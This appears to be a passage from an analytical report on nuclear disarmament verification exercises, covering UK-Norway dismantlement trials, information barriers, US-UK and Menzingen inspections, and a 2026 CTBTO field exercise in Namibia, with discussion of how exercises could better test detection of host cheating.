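By the end of the visit, the two sides had agreed on the outline of a monitoring plan. The inspectors had insisted on having a second way to check at every point in case the first, such as a seal, failed. The plan lacked detail, so the exercise planners filled the gaps at a meeting outside the game and gave the players the results as fictional minutes, which many of the British players did not read. When the teams met again in June, they had to negotiate many details before the inspectors could start.

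### June 2009: following the bomb

The monitoring visit took several days. Each morning the teams met in a low-security room where the inspectors could use their own computers. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches and went through a metal detector to enter the secure area. They took notes on numbered pads that the host collected and checked.

The inspection went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors swept the empty rooms with gamma and neutron detectors to check that they contained no radioactive material. Using both kinds made it harder to hide something behind shielding.
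2. They had seals placed inside the rooms, and from then on monitored every person, tool and container going in or out. The only exceptions were the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
3. Torland presented the bomb in a sealed container, and the information barrier showed a green light.
4. Torland's staff took the bomb apart in stages, out of the inspectors' sight.
5. After each stage, the inspectors used the barrier on the container said to hold the pit, the bomb's supposed plutonium core. They checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors, and a container could leave only if it held nothing radioactive.
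6. They followed the sealed pit container to a monitored store, and swept the rooms again to make sure that nothing had stayed behind.

The inspectors never saw the dismantling, so they worked by elimination, as inspectors did in 1967. If radioactive material went into a closed area, only one radioactive container came out, and nothing radioactive remained, then the material must be in that container. This reasoning is sound only if nobody can move anything in or out unnoticed, which is why the seals mattered.

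The host supplied the seals and could have kept duplicates, so the inspectors marked each one with glitter set in adhesive, which forms a random pattern that is very hard to copy. They photographed the pattern when they applied the seal and again later, then switched rapidly between the two pictures on a screen. Any speck that had moved would appear to blink. The method was effective but slow because there were so many seals.

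### Where custody could have failed

Some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls. Others were in places that were hard to photograph clearly, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. These weaknesses were probably tolerable for a few days, but over months a government would have time to find and exploit them.

Covered equipment was a harder problem. Torland hid some of its dismantling tools under shrouds, but the inspectors could not seal the shrouds because the staff needed to use the tools. A shroud could have hidden a shielded box for smuggling out the pit, or a second radioactive source to put in its place. The partners had no solution and wrote that the problem needed further thought.

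An employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a door and disturbed the seals. The inspectors noticed, and footage from cameras that existed only in the scenario cleared the employee. Someone involved in the exercise must therefore have supplied the explanation. A cheating host would also offer an innocent explanation, and the inspectors would need real footage to check it.

The host also lost control at times. Torland's staff were supposed to take all the measurements while the inspectors watched, but Cliff and colleagues reported that the inspectors took them all because of a misunderstanding. Torland had too few people to escort the inspectors and help them with their work, and inspectors were sometimes alone with the containers. At a real weapons site, this might have been a serious breach of security. Torland still said afterwards that its national security had not suffered.

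The inspectors reported a "high degree of confidence" that the declared bomb had gone through the declared process. They had received four green lights, believed they had kept an unbroken chain of custody, and called Torland's cooperation exemplary. VERTIC thought the team could have only some confidence in the dismantling, and that the host's friendliness had contributed to the inspectors' stronger finding.

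Even perfect custody would not have shown that the object was an Odin bomb when custody began. The partners called this the initialization problem and accepted that neither the barrier nor Torland's documents solved it. The barrier could confirm only that the declared radioactive material was present, so a dummy bomb containing some of that material would have passed. Torland's documents gave the bomb's serial number, dimensions and part of its history, but a host can forge documents. Several inspectors felt that their custody had begun too late. The 1997 American study had similarly suggested following a warhead from its storage site.

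### Nobody was trying to cheat

Cliff and colleagues stated that "no evasion was practiced" in the 2008 and 2009 exercises. The planners did not intend either side to win or lose, and had told both teams that the process was collaborative.

The inspectors' confidence was correct because Torland was honest, but nobody knows whether they would have become suspicious of a dishonest Torland. The disturbed seals were the nearest thing to a test of detection, and they showed only that the inspectors could notice interference by someone who was not trying to hide it.

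After the exercise, the teams identified several moments when Torland could have diverted material or faked a reading. The UK-Norway Initiative questioned in its 2010 paper whether a host would take the risk, because these opportunities were unpredictable and unlikely to recur. This is a reasonable point about chance lapses, such as an inspector looking the wrong way. But a host also chooses where to put the shrouds, supplies the detectors and knows the timetable weeks ahead. A government planning to cheat would build its plan around those advantages, and the exercise tested none of them. In particular, the teams only pretended to check the host's equipment for tampering, although such tampering had nearly always fooled the inspectors in 1967.

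### December 2010: a less helpful host

The Norwegian site was not a high-security facility, so the players could simulate the security measures only in a limited way. For the third exercise, the partners moved to an AWE site in Britain, and each country played the role that matched its real nuclear status. Staff from AWE and the defence ministry played Torland. The Norwegian inspectors included people who had inspected chemical plants for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, worked on nuclear safeguards, or played hosts in the earlier exercises. To stay within the NPT, AWE used a low-security building unconnected with real dismantlement, and its security staff imitated the controls of a weapons plant.

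The planners also changed the host's character. This time Torland was to put security first, have little experience of inspections, and react to requests instead of offering help. The planners did not tell Torland to cheat, and no published account of the exercise mentions cheating. They expected a confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

| | June 2009 | December 2010 |
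|---|---|---|
| Host | Norway | Britain |
| Inspectors | Britain | Norway |
| Site | Norwegian nuclear site | Low-security building at an AWE site |
| Task | Follow one bomb through dismantling | First visit to a storage and receipt building |
| Host's attitude | Cooperative | Security first, reactive |
| Inspectors' confidence | High | Low |

The UK-Norway Initiative's report on the exercise, *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, describes several refusals on the first day. The Norwegians had expected a full briefing with plans of the building, but Torland would not release maps, allow satellite position readings, or reveal how it transported the bombs. The inspectors asked to see and count all ten Odin bombs, and to learn the container's dimensions and construction. Torland declined to describe the container, saying it was part of the bomb's physical protection.

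Torland cited explosives and radiation rules in allowing only four inspectors at a time into the building, for at most 75 minutes. These limits also made the visitors easier to manage. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied only to the room where the container stood, but Torland meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing, so the inspectors lost much of their time getting dressed.

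The teams tried out a useful procedure for seals. Torland laid out a selection, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away for destructive testing. Torland's staff carried the other in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight until the staff had fixed the seals to the container. If Torland had doctored many of the seals, the inspectors would probably have found a doctored one in the set they took away. But both sides lost sight of the bag at times on the way in, and a few seconds might be enough to swap the seals.

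The inspectors left without knowing how material might be diverted from the building, or how the work there fitted into the dismantling as a whole. The report on the exercise nevertheless credited them with meeting their objectives, though with low confidence. Five years later, the partners' 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, acknowledged more bluntly that the team had not developed a suitable inspection strategy. The later judgment seems fairer, since the visit was meant to prepare one.

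The partners concluded that a cooperative host could make inspection easier and raise confidence. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because they changed the host's attitude, the security rules, the site, the inspectors and the task at the same time. The source of the confidence also matters, because building plans give inspectors evidence they can check and a host's pleasant manner does not.

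The 2010 exercise did, however, convey the constraints on a nuclear state. Norwegian participants told Plant that it was a turning point, because they now saw that the security problems the British had described were real.

### The information barrier

The other half of the project was to build an information barrier that both countries could trust. Each radioactive material gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. In the barrier, a germanium detector measures these energies, and a small computer compares them with the pattern of the declared material. The barrier shows a green light if enough of that material is present and a red light otherwise. The computer then deletes the measurements.

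The two prototypes used in June 2009, one built in each country from a joint design, tested for cobalt-60. After 2010 the partners adapted the barrier to measure plutonium. Plutonium for weapons is mostly the isotope plutonium-239, with relatively little plutonium-240, so the new version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. If the threshold is nine to one, a sample with 94 parts of plutonium-239 to six of plutonium-240 (nearly 16 to one) gets a green light, and a sample with 70 parts to 30 (about 2.3 to one) gets a red light. The inspectors learn whether the ratio is above the threshold, but not the exact ratio, which the host may consider secret.

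In autumn 2012 the partners tried the barrier on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then improved its accuracy, and in 2014 tested the new method on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to assess how often the barrier would wrongly show green or red in a laboratory, but their 2015 paper gives no error rates. They also warned that the lights would be harder to interpret when the contents of a container were unknown.

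A lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also get a green light from the improved barrier, so a green light still does not mean that the box contains a warhead. An earlier device, developed by the United States, Russia and the IAEA, measured the mass of the plutonium as well, which would have ruled out a small lump but not a large one.

The host could have rigged the machine, but the inspectors could also have added a hidden memory or transmitter. *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, a British government paper, therefore requires inspection equipment to be incapable of acquiring sensitive information and able to perform only the agreed tasks. It is very hard to prove that a computer meets these conditions.

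The partners' main approach was to design simple equipment together. They built it from ordinary commercial parts in separate modules, so that the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then take the old one away to examine. VERTIC thought it most workable for the host to supply several copies of the equipment and let the inspectors choose among them.

Suppose the host supplies ten circuit boards and has altered one. The inspectors randomly choose one to use and four others to examine. The altered board has a 10 per cent chance of being used and a 40 per cent chance of being examined. If the host alters all ten, the inspectors are certain to examine an altered board. But this helps only if they can recognise the alteration, which may be tiny. They also cannot check the data processor after use, because it has handled secret measurements and the host would not let them take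 it away.

Software raised the same difficulty. The partners wrote one version of the program in Ada and another in assembly code to find out which would be easier to check. Ada is fairly easy to read, but an inspector also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine. Assembly code is more laborious to read but needs less translation, because it is much closer to the instructions the processor carries out.

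The joint work left an important gap between the detector and the computer. The detector's signal contains secret information until the barrier filters it. Cliff and colleagues pointed out that somebody could copy or change the signal on its way to the computer, and that the project had not dealt with this link. The American tests of the 1960s had included a planned attack on a monitoring system's data link for a similar reason.

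### What the governments and VERTIC concluded

The governments thought the exercises had shown that a non-nuclear state could help verify dismantling without learning how to make a bomb. They also believed that inspectors should be able to maintain chain of custody "to a high degree of confidence" once the technology was good enough. The exercises reasonably support the first conclusion, though the secrets in them were mostly imaginary. The second is more of a forecast, because nobody had tried to break the chain.

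After the misunderstandings in 2010, the participants concluded that both sides should define their terms and settle detailed procedures well before a visit. They expected improvised visits to be of little use because a nervous host would restrict everything. They also came to think that inspectors could not judge what they needed to see in one building without knowing what the rest of the weapons complex did.

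In December 2011 the partners discussed the work in London with delegates from 12 non-nuclear states and the United States. The delegates widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. They also suggested that exercises with people from other cultures and backgrounds might turn out differently, so results from two friendly NATO members may not apply to other countries.

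VERTIC wanted more attention paid to human behaviour in exercises. It complained that most exercises treated inspectors almost like pawns on a chessboard, although people notice things, guess, get annoyed and make friends. During the UK–Norway exercises, the Norwegians had accused the British of asking for access merely to "probe the limits of the envelope", and arguments sometimes became heated. VERTIC advised hosts to explain their refusals, because an unexplained refusal looks suspicious. It also observed that no exercise had tried to find the best match between the information inspectors need and what a host is willing to give.

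Plant judged that the first three years had improved mutual understanding more than they had advanced the technology, and that their diplomatic value came mainly from the two countries cooperating at all. Britain was doing much more technical work with the United States at the time, with far less publicity. Plant recognised that this comparison was a little unfair to Norway, because the two nuclear states could legally share secrets.

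### Research on trust and confidence

The inspectors' reports had raised the question of what "high confidence" meant. In 2010 the partners wrote that discussing confidence ideally required a way to measure it. From 2013 to 2015 they worked with King's College London on six more exercises at a research reactor site in Kjeller, Norway. The participants were university students from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt.

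The researchers defined confidence as a judgment based on evidence and trust as a positive expectation about the other side's motives. An inspector can easily have one without the other. One who trusts a friendly host may have no means of noticing a swap, and excellent seals may give confidence even when the inspector distrusts the host.

The students attended lectures and a briefing on their rights and duties. They then played inspectors and hosts at an imaginary dismantling site where the chain of custody had broken. The inspectors had not seen what happened, so the teams had to discuss the cause and negotiate whether the break was acceptable. The situation closely resembled that of the disturbed seals in 2009. The researchers varied the technical information and the human factors, and collected reactions through questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and observation during play.

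Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues published the main results in a 2018 book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. According to a review by Brunts (2020), they found that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" and that treating verification as purely technical would be dangerous. When the inspectors could not observe something, they relied on their view of the host.

This fits what happened in 2009 and 2010, but it does not show whether trust made the inspectors' judgments better or worse. To find out, the researchers would need to run the same scenario with an accidental break in some sessions and a theft in others, and see whether the inspectors could tell the difference. The book acknowledged that cases involving hostility or possible deception needed further study. The data were also qualitative, as *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen,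 Bowen and colleagues, 2016) noted, so the research did not supply the measure of confidence that the governments had wanted.

In its 2015 paper, the UK-Norway Initiative warned that people who get to know each other may mistake trust in the other side for confidence in the process. It wrote that a good inspection system has to produce high confidence however little the two sides trust each other.

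### Since 2015

In 2016 the partners put the barrier's complete design online, including its code, performance data and studies of how to check the software. They described it as a research tool that was not ready for real inspections. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for flaws that the two teams missed. Some researchers have analysed it, but Plant found that it had not become central to later work. By then Britain and Norway were also working with the United States and Sweden on larger exercises.

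David Chambers presented the barrier to NPT members in 2009. His 2020 slides, *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, still listed these key challenges: how to know that an item is a nuclear weapon, how to keep custody of weapons and monitoring equipment inside secure sites, and how to trust the equipment.

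## Other exercises since 2000: warheads, storage sites and staged nuclear tests

Britain's work with Norway ran alongside a much more secret programme with the United States. The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement lets the two governments share classified information about nuclear weapons, so their teams could try an inspection method on a real warhead even if it revealed classified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, published a joint report with Britain on the first 15 years of this work, from 2000 to 2015.

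Other groups have since tried to prove that a storage site was empty and searched deserts for signs of a simulated nuclear test. These exercises gave inspectors more to find than the Norwegian ones did, but the organisers usually decided what there was to find and left the host little room to cheat.

### Visits to real weapons plants, 2002–2008

In May 2002 an American team played visitors from a foreign nuclear power at Burghfield, the plant where Britain assembles its warheads. The organisers drew partly on earlier practice runs for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The visitors had orders to learn as much as they could within the rules and to catch any mistakes the hosts made. Small disagreements grew into mistrust, and the leader of the host team came under considerable pressure, but the two sides eventually began to compromise.

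The British briefed some of the plant's staff and let them answer questions in their own words, accepting the risk that somebody would say too much. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, nobody did, despite some searching questions. This is better evidence than Torland's similar claim in the Norwegian exercise, because the hosts at Burghfield had real secrets and knew what they were.

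The Americans were more careful when their turn came to host in 2006, at Pantex, the Texas plant where inspectors had tried to tell real bombs from fake ones in 1967. Under an imaginary treaty, the United States would remove 200 plutonium cores of one type from its warheads, and the visitors had to learn enough about the plant to plan how inspectors could check the removal. The hosts wrote out answers to likely questions in advance. That protected their secrets, but the visitors at first wondered whether the people giving the answers really worked there. They became more confident as the hosts told them more.

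Both sides called the visit a success but concluded that Pantex could not have offered so much access without revealing classified information. Inspectors from Norway or Russia would have been given less access.

In September 2008 the teams spent two weeks at Burghfield practising chain of custody for two warheads, one based on uranium and the other on plutonium. The video surveillance was imaginary, and a physicist from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, did the job of the information barrier by hand. The players sometimes had to step out of their roles to agree on assumptions. One lesson was that inspectors need a careful handover between shifts, which doesn't arise in an exercise lasting an afternoon.

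A measurement campaign called Rocky Ridge, held at Livermore in June 2005, was the closest the two countries came to a blinded test. Scientists measured objects without knowing what they were and discussed what each seemed to contain. The organisers then showed them declarations of the kind a treaty partner might make. For each declaration, the group had to agree whether the measurements fitted it, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The organisers revealed what the objects were only after the group had finished.

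This is a good design, and it could produce both a detection rate and a false alarm rate if some of the declarations were false. The agency's description of the campaign gives no count of right and wrong answers. Unlike treaty inspectors, the scientists could study all the data, including secret measurements that an information barrier would have hidden.

### Avalonia and Tachonia

The largest exercise took place in 2010 and 2011. In *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, Hauck and Russell (2016) wrote that Britain played a country called Avalonia and the United States played one called Tachonia. The two sides spent about a year and a half negotiating an agreement, the equipment inspectors could use and how they would use it. In November 2011 the Tachonian inspectors went to Burghfield to verify that Avalonia was dismantling a warhead. The warhead was a detailed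 mock-up with imitation explosives but real fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion.

For their research, the two governments defined dismantlement as separating a warhead's fissile material from its high explosive. In the simplest case, one container goes into the workshop with both inside, and two containers come out. Inspectors could then check five things:

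1. The fissile container holds fissile material.
2. It holds no explosive.
3. The explosive container holds explosive.
4. It holds no fissile material.
5. All the fissile material is in the fissile container.

Inspectors can show fairly easily that something is present, because they need only a signal above an agreed level. But if Avalonia put three kilograms of plutonium in the container and kept one, the container could still pass that check. Absence is harder to show because shielding can block the signal. The fifth check is the hardest. Inspectors can try to measure all the material directly, though the technology for this was still immature, or they can try to show that there is none anywhere else.

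Looking everywhere else is much easier in a small space. The teams therefore enclosed the dismantling work in a controlled boundary, which they called a room within a room. It combined cameras, seals, panels that would show tampering, and radiation detectors at the exits. In Norway, inspectors had tried to seal an ordinary building, and some of their seals had peeled off the paint. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) lists trust in the equipment among the issues the exercise explored. That issue caused the worst trouble between the teams.

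Both the host and the inspectors need to trust an inspection device. The host certifies it by checking that it is safe to use near explosives and cannot carry secrets out of the building. The inspectors authenticate it by checking that it works as promised and that nobody has rigged it. The governments called this an inherent conflict, because whichever side handles the device last could alter it after the other side has finished checking.

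The negotiators had evidently not settled who would take part in authentication. Hauck and Russell, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, wrote that the inspectors did not expect to explain why they wanted certain checks, or why they thought a particular piece of equipment should be used or rejected. The host expected an equal say. The inspectors found its requests to join in and hear their reasons "intrusive and controlling", and when they refused, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

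The host had good reason to ask, because if inspectors bungled the check on a detector, it might give a wrong reading and an honest country would be accused of cheating. The inspectors may also have had a reason to keep quiet, although Hauck and Russell's quoted remarks do not mention it. A host who knows exactly where inspectors will look can tamper somewhere else. So an honest but nervous host and a dishonest one might ask the same questions.

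The exercise continued through to the dismantling visit despite the dispute. Afterwards, the two governments listed the conflict over equipment among the exercise's main results and held another workshop on authentication in June 2014. They also began jointly developing a radiation detector for doorways. Britain and Norway had chosen the same remedy, joint design, for their information barrier. Joint design helps each side better understand the machine, but each still has to check that the particular machine in front of it matches the design.

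The agency's accounts of the four exercises mention no deliberate cheating by a host. At Burghfield in 2011, the teams lost some confidence in each other because of a misunderstanding about procedure. The Norwegian exercises had shown that inspectors may trust a friendly host too much, and the Burghfield exercise suggests that they may also come to distrust an honest one.

### Exercises with more countries

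The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, made up of Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States, held an exercise named LETTERPRESS in 2017. The partners' March 2019 report on its lessons dealt with how to choose and deploy inspection equipment. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig 2023) cites it as one of many proposals that rely on passive neutron detection, or counting the neutrons that plutonium gives off by itself. The method is simple and reveals little about the weapon, but shielding can defeat it, and it is of no use against a weapon that contains only uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons.

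Members of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a larger group of countries with and without nuclear weapons, went through the dismantling of an imaginary warhead step by step. The partnership's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that tough challenges remained, but that the available technologies and procedures "provide a path forward" to dismantlement that several countries could monitor together. France and Germany later staged practical dismantlement exercises for the partnership at Jülich, in western Germany, in 2019 and 2022.

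A walkthrough of this kind is useful for finding differences in how countries understand seals and safety rules. As a test of inspectors, it has the same weakness as Melman's desk studies of the 1950s, because nobody has to hide or find anything. No detection rate has been found for LETTERPRESS or the partnership's exercises.

### Menzingen: showing that a weapon is absent

On 8 March 2023, six inspectors walked around an old air defence base near Menzingen, in central Switzerland, and tried to verify that it held no nuclear weapons. UNIDIR organised the experiment with the Swiss army, Princeton University, the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory and the Open Nuclear Network, a research group.

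The imaginary treaty required each country to move its shorter-range nuclear weapons away from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Podvig and the other organisers liked this idea partly because it avoids most of the argument over secrecy. If the host says there is no weapon in a building, inspectors do not need to learn anything about a weapon's design. They can also look more closely and use strong radioactive sources to check for shielding, which would be risky beside a real warhead.

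The base was about 600 metres long and 400 metres wide, with 32 hardened bunkers and 16 launch pads. The exercise involved six inspectors, six hosts led by Swiss officers, and six observers. UNIDIR wrote the inspection protocol and a script for the day.

#### The inspection protocol

The organisers based the protocol on two earlier treaties: the one that limited conventional forces in Europe and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It works like this:

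1. The inspecting country announces when and where its team will enter the host country, but not which site it will visit.
2. After arriving, the inspectors name the site. Within an hour, the host must stop vehicles and containers large enough to hold a weapon from leaving.
3. The host supplies a plan of the site, marking each building either as a possible weapons store or as an auxiliary building that could not hold one.
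4. The inspectors check the plan. If they doubt the label on an auxiliary building, they can ask to look closer, and the host may refuse. They can then photograph and measure the outside and refer the dispute to a joint commission.
5. They choose up to two of the possible weapons stores and go inside.
6. They can examine up to three objects there, using a method the two countries have agreed for that type of object.

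The inspectors found many things missing from the plan. Some were harmless, such as a barbecue area and a shelter labelled "Bierhalle" (beer hall). They also found an unmarked bunker. The hosts said it was part of the missile launch controls and would not let them in. The inspectors formally challenged this, measured the door and took a poor picture with an instant camera, which was good enough for them to conclude that the bunker was identical to those marked as possible weapons stores.

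Under a real treaty, this bunker would probably have been the most suspicious place on the base, and the inspectors would have left with only a photograph of its door. Under the protocol, the dispute would go to the joint commission, which might open the bunker to a later inspection, but by then a cheating host would have had plenty of time to empty it.

The script specified which two bunkers the inspectors would enter, and the organisers had already put objects in them. The inspectors found heaters, generators, boxes and a wooden stand-in for an underground weapons vault. The hosts pushed in the vault's cloth cover from both sides to show that there was no room for a bomb. The inspectors also tried some simple methods that the protocol did not include. One partly lifted a pallet and judged that it weighed less than 100 kilograms. A metal container sounded empty when tapped. These checks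 are inexpensive and reveal almost nothing secret, although a host who expected them could change how a container sounded.

Because the script fixed the choice of bunkers, the experiment did not test how well inspectors choose. If one of the site's 32 bunkers held a hidden weapon, inspectors choosing two at random would have a one-in-16 chance of picking it. If eight bunkers held weapons, the chance of picking at least one of them would be about 44 per cent. Podvig would object that the aim is to discover a whole store of weapons, with its guards and vehicles, rather than a single bomb. That is reasonable if the worry is a base secretly kept ready for war, but less reassuring if a country might hide just a few weapons.

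#### What satellites could add

The ban on removing items came rather late. At Menzingen the inspecting side announced its visit at 13:00 on 6 March and formally named the site 43 hours later, at 08:00 on 8 March. Podvig and Krabill, who designed the protocol, acknowledged that a host breaking the treaty would start clearing every likely site as soon as it heard inspectors were coming. Under New START, Russia had moved mobile missiles out of their bases after receiving notice of inspections, as the treaty allowed.

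They proposed to deal with this by watching the site from above. The inspecting country can choose a date with good viewing conditions and photograph the site during the waiting period. If it also orders pictures from commercial satellites, the host can't be sure when someone is watching. Emptying a whole store would take several vehicles or aircraft, and outside analysts have used satellite images to spot the security convoys that accompany nuclear weapons.

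The organisers obtained images of Menzingen that supported the work on the ground. Podvig and Krabill concluded that a host could never be confident of hiding movements at the base. That seems right for a convoy but more doubtful for one bomb in an ordinary van, particularly if the host waits for cloud or darkness.

#### What the detectors read

The radiation measurements were a small blind test. The Spiez Laboratory put radioactive material in two containers and left two others empty, and the inspectors did not know which were which. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) gives the readings.

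| Bunker | Contents of the container | Radiation measured | Counts | Alarm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Nothing | Neutrons | 45 | 28 | False alarm |
| 202 | Californium-252 | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 | Correct alarm |
| 204 | Nothing | Gamma rays, plutonium range | 130 above background | 146 | Correctly cleared |
| 205 | Depleted uranium | Gamma rays, uranium range | 1,744 | 52 | Correct alarm |

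The detectors picked up both sources easily, but this was not a hard test. Neither source had significant shielding, and the californium reading was 160 times the threshold. The depleted uranium contained as much uranium-238, the detector's target isotope, as 11 or 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

The empty containers were more informative, because one of the two set off the neutron alarm and the other came close. The team had measured the natural neutron background and set the alarm four standard deviations above it. The standard deviation of such counts is roughly the square root of the count, so a threshold of 28 implies a background of about 13. Chance would push an empty container over that threshold less than 1 per cent of the time.

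The problem in Bunker 201 was that neutrons had leaked in from the californium in Bunker 202, but the team had measured the background outdoors because nobody could move the container. After the experiment, with the sources gone, the count in the bunker was only 1.5. If the team had measured the background inside Bunker 201 without the container, while the californium was still next door, it would presumably have counted about 45 neutrons. The threshold would then have been about 72, and the container would have passed.

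In Bunker 204 the team pointed its gamma-ray detector at a wall to measure the background and towards the doors to measure the container. Lepowsky and colleagues thought this change of direction was the most likely reason the count rose by about 7 per cent, nearly enough for a second false alarm. The detector had also spent hours moving between warm rooms and air at about 5°C, which can throw off its calibration, but they saw no clear sign that this had affected the results.

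In the script, the containers in Bunkers 201 and 204 stood in for two of the objects the inspectors had found earlier. Because of the false alarm, the inspectors formally reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons, even though the host had been honest about the container that caused it and the inspectors had followed the agreed procedure. A real government receiving that report would have had to decide whether to believe its rival.

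The physicists concluded that negotiators should try to secure the right to move objects before measuring them, and that teams should practise in the conditions they will meet in the field. They also suggested using neutrons to look for plutonium and gamma rays to look for uranium, because their gamma-ray device was prone to false alarms for plutonium.

They also described a trick that nobody tried, in which a host hides a radioactive source nearby while inspectors measure the background, then takes it away. If the hidden source had raised the neutron background to 4,300 counts, for example, the threshold would have been about 4,560, and the inspectors would have passed the container of californium. Anyone who knew what background to expect would find such a high count odd, so a clever host would use a weaker source and some shielding. A country might also store its weapons in pieces, with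 the nuclear parts in containers too small for inspectors to examine.

Podvig and Krabill did not see catching violations in the act as the main purpose of inspections. They thought that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly and that unwillingness to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of one. This may be true of past treaties, but the exercises in Norway and at Burghfield suggest that a host's manner can easily mislead inspectors.

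### Searching for a staged nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna is preparing for inspections. If a network of sensors detected a suspicious tremor, a member could ask for inspectors to search the area. The CTBTO has practised such searches in three large exercises, held in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

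The treaty allows a search area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors can search from the ground and the air for craters, cracks and fresh digging, and set out seismometers to detect small aftershocks. They can also take samples to test for radioactive gases that seep up from an underground explosion. Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Xenon-133, one of the most useful gases, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so only about 2 per cent is left after a month. Later in an inspection, the team can use slower methods such as ground-penetrating radar and, eventually, drilling.

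The Kazakh exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had set off hundreds of nuclear explosions, while Jordan had never had one. The American field test FT-1A in 1967 had also used one place near a real test site and one far from any. Traces of real explosions make a search more realistic, but they can spoil the scoring because inspectors may find evidence of an explosion that is not in the scenario.

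It is difficult to say how well the inspectors did in Kazakhstan or Jordan, because the sources consulted for this report don't list what the organisers planted, or how much the inspectors found and how quickly. Participants in a CTBTO research programme later compared the two exercises and recommended better logistics and better ways of combining data, according to the Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

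#### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The third exercise was originally planned for Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). In January 2025, Sri Lankan officials were still making arrangements and expected the exercise to bring in more than 10 million euros, according to Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence's *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025). That November, the CTBTO (2025) announced that Namibia would host it instead.

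The exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment. The participants included stand-in inspectors nominated by member countries, the organisation's own staff and outside evaluators (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). They set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. From there, the inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for sites that the organisers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026).

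An area that size is too large to search entirely on foot. Suppose two inspectors walk at three kilometres an hour and can notice anything within 50 metres on either side. They cover 0.3 square kilometres an hour and would need 3,000 hours for the whole area. Ten pairs walking eight hours a day would take 38 days, almost all of the six weeks, and many inspectors have other work to do. So the team has to use aircraft, seismometers and good guesses to decide where to walk. An exercise on this scale tests those decisions much better than a trial at one suspicious hole.

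The exercise area lay around the Rössing uranium mine, and some of the soil there is naturally rich in uranium (Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026)). Inspectors therefore had to distinguish suspicious radioactivity from ordinary radioactivity, so an exercise there can measure false alarms as well as detections.

The organisers used no nuclear material. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Kommersant (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026) that an international group of experts had written the scenario and placed physical evidence on the ground. Separate teams then played the inspectors, the inspected country and the countries that had asked for the inspection. The exercise used artificial radioactivity data, so it could test whether inspectors took samples in the right places and interpreted the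 results correctly, but not whether their instruments would have detected a faint real trace.

This kind of exercise has most of what a blinded test needs. The CTBTO could publish how many planted sites the inspectors found, how long each took to find and how often they suspected a harmless site. By early December 2026, two weeks after the exercise ended, no such results had turned up.

Summers and Bramnik wrote in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that the exercise should "demonstrate" existing and new capabilities and allow for a review of them. The organisation also planned to bring about 80 diplomats, officials and technical experts to watch. As with Exercise First Look in 1968, organisers who wanted to impress these visitors would have some reason to make the inspectors' task easy.

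### How much freedom the host had to deceive

In most of these exercises the host could negotiate, and in some it could refuse. Cheating was another matter.

| Exercise | What there was to find | Who chose it | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Ridge, 2005 | The identity of measured objects | Organisers | Nothing; the scientists shared all the data |
| US–UK dismantlement, 2011 | No reported violation | Nobody | Bargain, restrict access, question the inspectors' checks |
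| Menzingen, 2023 | Radioactive sources in two of four containers | Organisers | Refuse access to some buildings |
| Namibia, 2026 | Signs of an imaginary nuclear test | International scenario group | Play the inspected country in dealings with inspectors |

Menzingen and Namibia went further than the Norwegian exercises because there was something for the inspectors to find. But a source that a laboratory technician puts in a box stays there, whereas a host that is really cheating watches the inspectors, works out what they suspect, and moves the evidence or changes its story. The laboratory staff in the 1967 bomb test had a little of this freedom and used it to refine their tricks.

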